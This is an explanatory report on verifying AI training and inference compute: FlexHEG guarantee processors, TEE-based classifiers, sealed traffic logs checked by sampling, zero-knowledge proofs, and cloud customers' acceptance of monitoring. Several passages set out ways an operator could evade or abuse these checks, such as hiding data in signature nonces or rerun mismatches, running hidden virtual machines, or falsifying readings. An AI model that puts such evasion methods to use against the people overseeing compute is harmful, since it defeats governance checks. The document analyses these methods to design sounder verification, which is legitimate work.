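FlexHEG adds two things to an accelerator: a small auxiliary chip called the guarantee processor, and a tamper-resistant enclosure around both chips. A check has five steps:

1. The parties agree on a rule and sign it. The guarantee processor accepts the rule only if enough of them have signed.
2. The guarantee processor reads the data and instructions that enter and leave the accelerator, and some of the accelerator's internal state.
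3. It compares what it has read with the rule, inside the enclosure.
4. It signs a verdict with a private key that never leaves the enclosure.
5. The chip's owner passes the verdict to the recipient, who checks the signature.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the key, so nobody can use a captured processor to sign false verdicts. The guarantee processor could also enforce the rule, for instance by refusing to continue a run past the threshold.

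Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, favour a version with an interlock, a component on the accelerator's main data path that the guarantee processor can read. The interlock makes it harder for an operator to show the processor one workload while running another. They suggest building it into the network card, because other companies could make the card without redesigning the accelerator.

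However, a network card can monitor only the traffic that passes through it. In the 70-billion-parameter run, that would include the pipeline messages and gradients but not the tensor-parallel traffic on NVLink. The guarantee processor could also read the GPU's memory directly, though Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated operator might falsify those reads.

The guarantee processor can check a computation without repeating all of it. In one version, the developer's software declares each operation as the accelerator performs it, and the guarantee processor recomputes a random sample of the results. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving the guarantee processor about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell GPU.

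### Counting operations across a cluster

Each guarantee processor monitors only its own part of a run, but a training threshold applies to the total. To track the total, Petrie and Aarne propose that each interlock keep a log of every chip that could have contributed to the data it holds, with each chip's operation count. The interlock attaches this log to everything it sends. The receiving interlock adds any chips missing from its own log and, for the rest, keeps the higher count.

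Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. A's log shows 2,000 operations for A and 1,000 for B, or 3,000 in total. If the chips had passed a single running total instead, B would have returned 3,000, and A would have added its own 2,000 again and reported 5,000.

The log needs about 30 bytes per chip, so for 1,024 GPUs it would add 30 kilobytes to pipeline messages of 134 megabytes. After 90 days, the entries would total about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, so the verdict under a 10²⁶ threshold would be a pass.

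A company could try to cheat by stopping a run just below the threshold, saving the model and loading it into what looks like a new run. To prevent this, an auditor could approve data from outside, or the interlock could accept it only after a delay. With a three-month delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations per run, Petrie and Aarne calculate that reaching 10²⁷ operations would take at least 30 months.

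In Petrie and Aarne's version, the exported certificate contains the detailed log, so that anyone who combines several results later can avoid counting the same work twice. Including the log threatens secrecy, because a recipient would learn how many GPUs the company used and how much work each one did. That is enough to estimate the amount of training text if the model's size is known. To export only a verdict, the guarantee processors would have to encrypt the log for one another and release only the result of the comparison with the threshold.

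### A classifier in a trusted execution environment

Existing chips could run a simpler check in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which shields a program from the machine's operator. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer has certified, producing an attestation. A regulator could publish a classifier like Rahman and Tajdari's and have operators run it in a TEE next to their GPUs. The recipient would then get an answer such as "training" or "not training", with proof of which program produced it.

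*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes gaps in that proof. An attestation covers only what the hardware measured. If the classifier's alarm threshold were in a settings file outside the measurement, the operator could raise it until nothing counted as training, without changing the hash. The operator could also start a second virtual machine without the classifier on the same hardware. Gloria Z estimates that hiding 1 percent of a 10,000-GPU data centre in this way would yield 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days.

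The classifier also relies on power and utilization readings from outside the TEE, which the operator could still falsify.

| | FlexHEG with an interlock | Classifier in a TEE |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker can see | Traffic through the interlock, and possibly the GPU's memory | Whatever readings the host machine supplies |
| How an operator might evade it | Break into the enclosure or falsify memory reads | Run other software, change unmeasured settings or supply false readings |
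| What it still needs | An auditable guarantee processor, a strong enough enclosure, and software that can verify operations and apply rules automatically | Readings signed by the GPU, proof that no other software ran, and better protection against physical attack |

An interlock would also pick up a hidden virtual machine's traffic, because it monitors the chip rather than a single program. Neither method detects work on chips that the operator hasn't declared and that lack the mechanism.

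### How close each method is to use

TEEs are already in commercial use. Gloria Z describes private AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and the start-up Tinfoil that rely on them, and on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips the protection covers several GPUs at once. But as of 2026, the compliance check that would run inside a TEE is still a research project. She reports that research on using TEEs for verification has used small models on ordinary processors, and that nobody has yet shown that the techniques work with frontier models in production.

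FlexHEG is further from use. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) reported in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a proof of concept was under way. It used off-the-shelf parts at less than $5,000 a unit and wasn't meant to be fully secure. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still called flexHEGs "conceptual hardware modules". In June 2026, Gloria Z still considered TEEs closer to production than other hardware-based approaches.

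The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. It has to let up to 1,200 watts of heat escape from each chip without leaving a way in for an attacker's tools. Engineers also need to replace broken parts, and Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 GPUs, had 466 interruptions in 54 days. They think states could probably break into even the best enclosures now on sale, which protect small cryptographic devices.

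Petrie and Aarne's estimates for the main components add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, propose a three-year, $30 million programme to build a prototype and demonstrate it in a realistic setting. They argue that the industry is unlikely to do this without help, because no company has the right mix of skills, resources and incentives.

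Deployment would take longer still. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready by 2027, but they estimated that chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier development, counting from when a manufacturer began work. Even if one had begun in April 2025, when they published the estimate, the change would finish between late 2028 and early 2033. Adding a guarantee processor to existing servers could be faster, perhaps taking two to four years if it proved easy.

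### What a verdict reveals

A verdict has to contain more than a yes or no, or the recipient couldn't tell which chip it came from or which rule it refers to. For the 70-billion-parameter run, it might look like this:

| Field | Sample entry | What it could reveal | A less revealing entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip identity | Device 5C1E-0417 | The number of GPUs in the run, if each one reports | One identity for the whole fleet |
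| Time | 1 March 2026, 09:14, to 30 May 2026, 09:14 | When the run started and ended | First half of 2026 |
| Software hash | A3F9…E210 | When the company changed its program, or whether another customer uses the same one | A hash of the checking program only |
| Rule version | Training threshold, version 2.1 | The type of work, if different rules apply to different types | The same rule for everyone |
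| Result | Pass: below 10²⁶ operations | One yes-or-no fact | None |

The result is probably the least sensitive field. A rival might already have guessed that a 1,024-GPU run was below 10²⁶ operations, but it might not have known that the run ended on 30 May. Reporting only the half-year wouldn't hide that date if the verdict arrived on 31 May. To hide the date, the regulator would have to collect verdicts on fixed dates, including from companies with nothing to report.

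Hiding the chip's identity makes enforcement harder, because the regulator must account for every chip. A company could instead register all its chips once and send a single verdict covering the whole fleet. The regulator would know the size of the fleet but not how many chips each run used.

A recipient could work out what went into the software hash by hashing guesses and looking for a match, even though nobody can feasibly reverse a good hash. Suppose the hash covered only the model's dimensions, and the recipient considered 200 widths, 150 depths, 20 numbers of attention heads and 50 vocabulary sizes. That makes 30 million combinations, which an ordinary computer could hash in under a minute. Adding a long, secret random number to the input before hashing would prevent this.

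An out-of-date rule version could also show that the chip lacks a security update, which would be useful to an attacker.

### How yes-or-no answers accumulate

One yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but a recipient who can choose each question after seeing the last answer can learn a lot. Suppose a model's size could be anything up to about 1.05 trillion parameters, in steps of a million, which gives 1,048,576 (2²⁰) possibilities. If the recipient keeps asking whether the size is at least the midpoint of the remaining range, each answer halves that range, and 20 answers identify the size.

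| Question | At least this many parameters? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524 billion | No | 0 to 524 billion |
| 2 | 262 billion | No | 0 to 262 billion |
| 3 | 131 billion | No | 0 to 131 billion |
| 4 | 65.5 billion | Yes | 65.5 to 131 billion |
| 5 | 98.3 billion | No | 65.5 to 98.3 billion |
| 10 | 70.7 billion | No | 69.6 to 70.7 billion |

Each answer halves the range of possible sizes, so after 20 answers the recipient knows the size to the nearest million parameters. A regulator could learn this without asking for the size outright, by revising a size limit 20 times and requesting a new verdict after each revision.

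Fixing the thresholds in advance greatly reduces the leak. Twenty fixed thresholds divide the possible sizes into 21 ranges, compared with more than a million for 20 adaptive ones. But this works only if the rules are simple thresholds. The answers to 20 fixed questions about the binary digits of the parameter count would reveal the exact figure, so customers need to be able to see what the rules are as well as how many there are.

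Even one fixed threshold leaks information if the recipient can ask about it repeatedly. The 70-billion-parameter run does about 3.5 × 10²² operations a day, so under a threshold of 10²⁴, daily verdicts would change from pass to fail on the 29th day. Someone who knew the start date could calculate the company's computing speed to within about 4 percent. A single verdict at the end would show only that the run had crossed the threshold.

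The limit on questions also has to apply to the whole run. All 1,024 GPUs do nearly the same work, so a recipient restricted to one question per chip could ask 20 chips a different question each. FlexHEG's log for counting operations could help, because it already identifies the chips that contributed to a result. The guarantee processors could keep one tally of questions for that group and stop answering once it reached the limit.

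### Inspecting what leaves the chip

Petrie and colleagues said in their 2024 report that flexHEG would never send information out without the owner's permission and review. The processors could even run on a network with no internet connection, with the owner carrying verdicts out and rule updates in. O'Gara and colleagues also recommend that hardware share data only with the knowledge and consent of its owner or operator. But refusing permission may be revealing, because a regulator will probably treat a missing verdict as a fail if every other company submits a pass.

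The owner can review the verdict only if they can read it. Petrie and colleagues would let a guarantee processor encrypt messages for a regulator, which would stop the owner from checking them. A safer design would have the processor sign the verdict in plain text and let the owner encrypt it before sending.

Other messages can leak information before the chip exports a verdict. In one version of flexHEG, each guarantee processor requests permission from an outside authority before sending data to a list of other chips. These lists would reveal much of the company's parallelism layout, though Petrie and Aarne see that transparency as a possible benefit for international agreements. Their alternative stores the other chips' public keys locally, so the processor doesn't need to request permission.

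A dishonest guarantee processor could also hide data in a verdict that looks normal. Many signature methods use a new random number for each signature, often 32 bytes long. The processor could replace that number with data, which a manufacturer that had kept a copy of the signing key could recover. A single verdict could carry the model's width and depth and the batch size. If all 1,024 GPUs signed a verdict every hour for 90 days, they could leak about 71 megabytes, which is far too little for the model's 140 gigabytes of weights but more than enough for the training code.

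The owner couldn't detect such a message by reading the verdict, because they would see only a valid signature. A signature method that allows only one valid signature per verdict would close this channel. The time when a verdict leaves the chip could also carry a few bits, so the owner should send verdicts on a fixed schedule. These measures block known channels but don't rule out others.

### Whether trust has only moved

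The most serious objection to flexHEG is that the guarantee processor can access far more information than any recipient of telemetry could. It may be able to read the accelerator's memory, which holds the weights and the training data. Instead of trusting a regulator with sensitive readings, the customer has to trust the processor's maker and anyone who can change the rules.

Petrie and Aarne's main reply is to make the processor's design and rules open source, so that outsiders could study the design and compare it with physical scans of randomly selected chips. A dedicated processor would be easier to audit than a GPU because it is smaller and simpler, and its maker could publish the design without revealing the GPU's trade secrets. Customers could also use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority's answer.

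Open designs make a hidden back door harder to include, but they don't prove that a particular customer's chip matches the published design. Scanning a random sample could miss a few altered chips sent to one buyer. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that a state involved in the design or manufacturing could add weaknesses that are very hard to find. Majority voting protects the verdict but not the customer's secrets, because all three processors have access to the data and one compromised processor is enough to leak it.

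TEEs have a similar problem with keys. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a chip's key doesn't need the chip to produce valid attestations for software that never ran. She considers having to trust a few hardware vendors the hardest part of the approach to accept. Inspectors could visit the factories, but customers would then have to trust the inspectors. If the key were derived from tiny physical variations in the chip or its enclosure, the manufacturer wouldn't have to install one, but someone would still have to record which keys belong to genuine chips.

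A guarantee processor could require signatures from several parties, such as five out of seven governments, before it accepted an update to its rules. No single government could then add a rule that exported more data, but any five could do so over the objections of the other two. Any three could also block an update, including an urgent security fix. An update could also change who has the right to approve later ones.

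Petrie and colleagues' 2024 report proposes that chip owners always be able to return to a minimal set of rules, such as a limit on cluster size, to protect them from increasingly intrusive updates. But if someone found a security flaw in this fallback, any operator could return to it and exploit the flaw.

The parties that sign updates might also be able to switch the chips off. Under one option, a guarantee processor that didn't receive an update every few months would block the accelerator. The circuit that responds to tampering is separate so that nobody can trigger it remotely, but the signatories could still stop the chips by not signing updates. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to impose a bad rule but easier to cause a shutdown.

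### Contesting a wrong verdict

A company that receives a wrong verdict may have to reveal its workload to prove its innocence, which defeats the purpose of keeping the readings private. This is a bigger problem with classifiers than with operation counts, because both sides can recheck a count using a fixed rule. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier has a 3 percent false-alarm rate, so a GPU running only inference would wrongly fail the check about 86 times a day if it received a verdict every 30 seconds.

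Petrie and Aarne suggest that the company could build a different, harmless workload that triggers the same error and show that to the regulator. This could work if the company can run the checker often enough to find such an example. But the same access would let a dishonest company adjust a forbidden workload until it passed. Keeping the classifier secret would make cheating harder, but it would also remove the openness that is supposed to make customers trust it.

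An independent inspector could repeat the check on the company's premises and report only whether the original verdict was right. This would work only if the chip had kept a sealed log of the disputed work, and the company would have to show the inspector much of what the verdict was meant to hide. If the enclosure had wrongly detected tampering and disabled the accelerator, a successful appeal couldn't repair the chip.

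## Keeping the logs sealed and checking samples of them

A sealed log can be made without a special chip. Cankaya's 2026 working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes a system that rival states could add to existing data centres without agreeing on a processor they both trust. Devices on the network cables hash all traffic going in and out. The operator keeps the traffic, and the verifier gets only the hashes. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. Computers in a sealed room on the operator's site then examine the traffic behind those hashes and release a short answer.

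Cankaya, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks it is almost impossible to build a chip that both sides trust. Specialists in nuclear arms control spent three decades trying to build mutually trusted electronics and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. The paper is a draft that invites corrections from experts, and nobody has built the whole system.

### What the taps send

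The taps go on every link between a group of AI servers and the outside world, but not on the links between GPUs, where the traffic would reveal the parallelism layout to anyone who read it directly. Each tap computes a 256-bit hash of a group of packets and sends the hash to the verifier. An optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives the operator a copy of what the tap sends. The operator can then recompute the hashes from its own records to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.

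A hash used in this way is a commitment, a short value that fixes some data in advance without revealing it. Suppose a tap hashes some packets in March, and the verifier asks for them in June. The operator has to produce data with the same hash, which altered data wouldn't have. The verifier already has the hash, so it would also treat missing data as a failed check.

The easiest way to cheat would be to prepare two versions with the same hash before sending either. This would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A million specialized chips, each computing 200 trillion hashes a second, would need about 54 billion years.

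As with the software hash in a verdict, the verifier could try to guess the data behind a commitment. Chatbots often send their answers one token at a time, which leaves only about 200,000 possibilities to try for each message. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, calculate that one specialized chip could recover passages of up to about seven tokens in a month. They recommend putting at least ten tokens in each message, or hashing 100 packets together.

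### Opening a sample

The verifier sends its choice of hashes into the sealed room over a one-way link, and the operator supplies the matching traffic. The room contains at least three separate computers, including one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier, and one by a third party. Each computer checks the traffic against the hashes, reruns the work that supposedly produced it, and tests it against the agreed rule. They release an answer only if they all agree. When nothing is wrong, the answer may be only the list of hashes they checked.

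Suppose a fraction f of the logged segments breaks the rule, and the room opens k segments at random. Each one has a probability of 1 − f of being clean, so

chance of finding at least one violation = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 0.1 percent of segments break the rule and the verifier opens 3,000 at random, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The total number of segments doesn't matter as long as it is much larger than the sample, so 3,000 checks work as well for a billion segments as for a million. The verifier can also spread the checks over time, for instance by opening 100 segments a day for a month.

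The formula assumes that the operator can't predict which segments the verifier will choose and that every check detects any violation present. If checks missed half of the violations, the chance of detection would fall to 78 percent.

Sampling works well for limiting the share of work that breaks a rule, but it will almost certainly miss a single forbidden request. In a fleet of 200,000 GPUs, 0.1 percent of the work is as much as 200 GPUs do. At the speed assumed earlier, those 200 could do about 6 × 10²³ operations in 90 days, a fifth of what the 70-billion-parameter run needs. Cankaya leaves open how much cheating would matter.

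### What leaves the site

This system handles much more sensitive data than telemetry does, but very little of it reaches the verifier.

| | Continuous telemetry | Sealed logs |
|---|---|---|
| What the equipment handles | Power, activity, memory in use, bytes sent | Prompts, answers, and any model files or training data that cross a tapped link |
| What the verifier receives | The readings | Hashes and short answers about samples |
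| What the verifier could infer | Model size, width, training schedule and more | Traffic volume, plus whatever repeated answers add up to |
| What a serious breach could expose | Past readings | Customers' conversations or the model's weights |

The verifier could estimate a model's size from the number of hashes. If each hash covers 100 packets of 1,500 bytes, loading the 70-billion-parameter model's 140 gigabytes of weights through a tapped link would produce a burst of about 930,000 hashes. Cankaya suggests that operators could label which hashes belong to a file, which would make the estimate easier.

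A Merkle tree could prevent this. The tap would hash the segments' hashes in pairs, then hash the results in pairs, and so on until one hash was left. It could send one final hash a minute, however much traffic there was. To open one segment out of about a million, the operator would supply the segment and 20 other hashes from the tree. The tap would have to pad every tree to the same size, or the number of extra hashes would reveal the traffic volume.

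### Securing the sealed room

The sealed room is the biggest risk for the operator, because the verifier's computer works there on unencrypted data. Cankaya proposes cutting the computers off from all other networks, comparing their outputs before releasing anything, and keeping the room under guard. The operator's own equipment would retransmit each answer to remove any message hidden in its timing or in the light signal. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. However, the room might need only three racks of servers and would be much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

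Deliberately making a computer fail could still leak one bit, so the two sides would have to agree on how many failures to tolerate. They would also need a way to tell cheating from a technical fault.

Rerunning the work takes fast GPUs that perhaps neither side fully trusts. Cankaya proposes that a simpler, trusted device give the GPUs only the inputs and compare their output with the output the operator claimed. A compromised GPU couldn't just copy the claimed output, because it wouldn't receive it.

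These measures require trusting guards, inspectors and cabling instead of a monitoring chip. The taps are useless if the operator can get results out by another route, such as a hidden radio or signals on the power lines. Like the on-chip checks, they also miss work on undeclared hardware.

### When the rerun doesn't match

GPUs round their results as they add numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. In a language model, that difference can change a token and then everything after it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt produced 80 different answers.

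They solve this by measuring how far an answer differs from a trusted rerun with the same random seed. More than 98 percent of tokens matched, and 300 tokens were enough to detect almost perfectly when a provider had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits. However, any tolerance for mismatches lets a dishonest operator hide data in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an operator could still hide about 0.1 bits per token. Across 200,000 busy GPUs, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

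Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that most of the mismatch is avoidable. Reruns gave identical results, except with a few kernels that add numbers in an unpredictable order, if the operator had recorded:

- the type of GPU
- the exact weights
- the parallelism layout
- the software versions and any custom kernels
- the batch size at each step

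Several of these are secrets that customers would want to keep out of telemetry, but here they go only to the sealed room.

With this information, an emulator running on ordinary processors reproduced, bit for bit, the calculations of a 4-billion-parameter model on four types of NVIDIA GPU. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, rerunning 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Three server processors could do that in a day without emulation, but Cankaya expects emulation to require at least ten times as much computation.

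The emulator doesn't yet support mixture-of-experts models, and it covers only inference. Some training kernels add gradients in an unpredictable order, so the operator would have to use kernels that add them in a fixed order.

### Storing the traffic

Storage looks affordable for inference. Cankaya and colleagues assume a data centre with 100,000 GPUs, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and allow 200 bytes for each token and its packaging. A year of output would require 1,260 petabytes of storage. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, which they estimate is under 1 percent of the data centre's cost. That price covers one copy and excludes the servers to run the drives, but compression and more efficient packaging could greatly reduce the volume.

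Training is much harder to log. In the 70-billion-parameter run, the gradient exchange alone would produce about 17,000 petabytes in 90 days. Cankaya suggests recording random samples of this traffic, or putting the taps around the whole cluster so that gradients never cross them. Taps around the cluster would record little of the training itself, so the operator would presumably have to commit to saved copies of the model.

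Saving the weights and optimizer state once an hour would take only about 2.4 petabytes of storage over the run. But a sealed room with 32 GPUs would need 32 hours to rerun one hour of training. If the operator also committed to a hash of the model after every step, the room could rerun a single four-second step in about two minutes. The operator would first have to rerun training from the last hourly copy to recreate the model just before that step. Doing this for 300 randomly chosen steps would occupy the whole cluster for about 150 hours, or 7 percent of the run's length. Checking training this way is arithmetically possible, but it depends on exact reruns of training, which neither of Cankaya's studies tested.

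### Replacing the room with zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An operator could use one to prove that the model it had committed to produced a particular answer, without giving the verifier's equipment access to the weights. Cankaya's backup plan is to replace the sealed room with such proofs once they are practical.

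Sampling makes even slow proofs useful. An earlier system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of the requests broke the rule.

Newer systems are much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, which is 41 to 50 times as long as running the model takes. But Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so it suits models whose weights are already public.

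FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, does hide the weights. Solberg describes it as handling a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters, 16 billion of which are used for each token. One H100 processes about 111 tokens a second, so it could prove 3,000 passages of 1,024 tokens in under eight hours. By default, however, each proof checks only the token that follows the passage.

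Both systems prove the output of a model modified to use only whole numbers in its calculations, and the company would have to serve that version to its customers. Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model picked the same most likely token as the original 86.3 percent of the time.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that requires less computation. The prover commits to all the intermediate results of a calculation, then reveals a few for the verifier to check. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 388 seconds for a zkLLM proof. But each check also shows the verifier some of the model's weights.

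Zero-knowledge proofs also have a drawback, especially for customers worried about telemetry. Cankaya notes that the standard methods hide the weights but require the architecture to be public. The verifier would therefore learn the number of layers and attention heads without having to infer them from readings. Researchers have hidden the architecture in proofs for convolutional networks, revealing only the model's approximate scale.

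Proofs of training lag well behind proofs of inference. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite a system that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of a small image network, and they consider proving every step impractical for large language models. In their scheme, the developer instead commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses test texts, and the developer proves how well the model does on them. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model. Such a proof can support a claim about what the model can do, but it can't show how much computing the training used, so it wouldn't help a regulator enforce a training threshold.

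## Whether cloud customers would accept monitored chips

Companies that rent cloud GPUs already let the provider collect a good deal of data about their usage. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes what providers collect, based on interviews and the privacy policies of six companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The last column of the table applies these findings to the 70-billion-parameter run, using the calculations from earlier sections.

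| Information | Does the provider have it? | What it could show about the run |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | 1,024 GPUs for 90 days |
| Power draw and traffic between servers | Yes, for maintenance | Steady training, and probably the parallelism layout |
| Activity of each GPU's cores and memory | Some providers do | Roughly how much arithmetic the run has done |
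| Performance counters for each number format | Unusual for an individual customer | The mix of 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic |
| Code, data and hyperparameters | Normally not | The full design of the model and its training |

Providers use their records to bill customers, market new services, keep equipment running and detect fraud. They also share some records with marketing vendors, fraud-prevention companies and governments that make enforceable requests. Heim and colleagues don't make clear which of these outsiders get workload readings and which get only names and billing details.

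Providers typically design their systems so that they cannot keep or inspect a customer's code, data or hyperparameters. This limit covers only direct inspection, so a provider could respect it and still estimate the model's width, a hyperparameter, from the size of the pipeline messages on its network. Heim and colleagues think that providers who started collecting counters for each number format would have to say clearly in their terms of service how they collect and analyse the readings.

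Customers who want more privacy can rent bare-metal servers, where they run all the software themselves. The provider still controls the network but has difficulty measuring core activity or reading performance counters. A chip that sent its own readings to an outsider would remove that added privacy.

### Why the recipient matters

A customer that doesn't mind its provider seeing utilization graphs may still object to anyone else seeing them. The provider has a reason to be discreet because it wants the customer to renew its contract, but other recipients have different incentives.

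The chip vendor has its own commercial reasons to monitor customers. O'Gara and colleagues mention buyers who connected large numbers of NVIDIA's gaming GPUs to train AI, in breach of the company's terms, because this can be cheaper than buying data-centre chips. Readings from the chips would help a vendor catch such buyers and keep the gaming and data-centre markets separate. NVIDIA already gets many of these readings from operators that use Fleet Intelligence, though that service is for data-centre GPUs.

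The EU already requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report total energy use, data traffic and other figures to regulators. These totals cover a whole facility, so they reveal little about any one customer unless that customer uses all of it.

The most worrying recipient of telemetry might be a cloud provider that competes with the customer, yet some AI developers already use such providers. Anthropic has a partnership with Google Cloud, although Google trains competing models. This is only weak evidence that other customers would accept the arrangement, since a large developer can negotiate protections that a small one can't. Heim and colleagues point out that many industries restrict how the owner of a platform may operate on it, and suggest a similar approach for cloud computing.

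### Cloud providers as record keepers and verifiers

Heim and colleagues want governments to use cloud providers much as they use banks, which identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions. Providers would give regulators high-level usage figures on request and release the details only for enforcement or legal proceedings. They would also check customers' declarations against their actual use of the hardware, and could cut off customers who broke the rules.

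For most customers, billing records would be enough to enforce a training threshold, because the number of GPUs and the length of the rental limit how much computing the customer could have done. If each GPU can do at most 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the 70-billion-parameter run could use no more than 8.0 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days, or 8 percent of the old US threshold. Reaching the threshold in that time would take about 12,900 of these GPUs running at full speed, or half as many if all the arithmetic were 8-bit. A regulator could exempt everyone who rented less than that without collecting any chip readings.

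Larger customers would need a closer look, and Heim and colleagues describe how a provider could check them:

1. The provider lists the hardware configurations it offers that could train a frontier model efficiently.
2. It records example workloads on each configuration, perhaps pooling the recordings with other providers that have similar hardware.
3. It uses the recordings to set technical thresholds or train a classifier.
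4. It asks each customer with such a configuration what the hardware is for, and compares the answer with the classifier's result.

The pooled recordings would closely resemble the libraries of labelled traces that fingerprinting attacks depend on. Heim and colleagues call the readings they would use non-confidential. But to show that classification works, they cite a classifier that used readings from individual servers to distinguish ten model architectures with 95 percent accuracy. A customer could fairly cite the same result as evidence that those readings are confidential.

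They also warn that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high when flagged customers are reported to a regulator. A provider that checked 200 honest customers a month would wrongly flag about ten of them, and each might then have to explain its work to show it did nothing wrong.

A developer could try to evade the check by splitting a run among several clouds. To detect this, competing providers would have to share information about their customers. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that this information is commercially sensitive and that sharing it could raise antitrust problems. Total GPU-hours might be enough to spot suspicious cases, and would reveal much less than utilization logs.

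### The US customer-identification proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed making some of these checks a legal duty, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024), US cloud providers would have had to do two things:

- verify the identity of foreign customers
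- report transactions in which a foreign customer might train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity

The department received 522 submissions, according to Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities*. Some warned that well-meaning AI developers would move to providers outside the United States. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, said in a joint letter with other trade associations that reporting on large AI models would "undermine trust" in US providers. According to Friedman's *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal* (2024), AWS predicted that the rule could drive customers to foreign clouds or to less secure hardware on their own premises. The i2Coalition (2024), a group of internet infrastructure companies, expected the rule to harm users who value the privacy of their commercial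 information.

Others objected mainly to the scope of the rule. Microsoft asked the department to drop data collection that it called "burdensome and ineffective" (Friedman, 2024, *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*). The software industry group BSA suggested handling the AI and cybersecurity parts separately. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, recommended starting with identity checks alone.

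The comments are only indirect evidence about monitored chips, since the two duties concerned customers' identities and the existence of large training runs. Cloud companies would also have had to pay for compliance, so they had a reason to object even if their customers didn't mind. Comments from trade associations can make it hard to tell providers' objections from customers'. For example, SIIA, which also filed comments (SIIA, 2024), has nearly 400 members, including cloud providers and companies in publishing, education technology and finance.

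Nobody has been able to test the prediction that customers would leave, because the rule hasn't taken effect. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order behind the rule's AI-reporting duty. The entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the Commerce Department appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn it. In November 2026, the department instead used export controls to restrict some foreign companies' remote access to advanced chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

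AWS's warning about customers moving to their own hardware applies less well to monitored chips. Customers could avoid a rule that applied only to cloud providers by buying their own GPUs, but if the GPUs themselves sent readings to a vendor or regulator, customers would have to find comparable chips without that feature.

### Which customers have the most to lose

A frontier developer with its own kernels probably has the strongest reason to refuse. In the earlier example, a good precision recipe let the company do the same training with 40 percent fewer GPUs, and the recipe would be worth more to a developer with a larger fleet. Rivals could also learn from a detailed log when the next model was nearly ready. Many developers run their own data centres, where no cloud provider sees any readings, so a monitored chip would be a bigger change for them than for a company that already rents.

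These developers are also the customers a regulator most wants to check, and they buy enough chips to influence the terms. They would probably accept a report of total GPU-hours, or a signed verdict, much more readily than continuous reporting of performance counters.

A company that fine-tunes an open model has much less to hide. Suppose an insurer adapts a public 8-billion-parameter model to its claims records, using eight GPUs for a day. Anyone can look up the model's architecture and size. Even at full speed, the job would use only 6.9 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a thousandth of a percent of the old threshold. The insurer's main secret is its data, which nobody has recovered from once-a-second utilization readings. Its lawyers might still object to sharing those readings with a new recipient, but the insurer would lose little by doing so.

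A public body may care more about which government could get the readings than about what they contain. Heim and colleagues give several reasons for distrust between countries:

- China's 2017 intelligence law requires companies to assist the state's intelligence work if directed.
- A 2018 US law was a response to limits on the government's access to data that US providers stored abroad.
- In 2022, the US government used foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts.
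- Europe's top court has struck down two successive agreements on transferring personal data to the United States.

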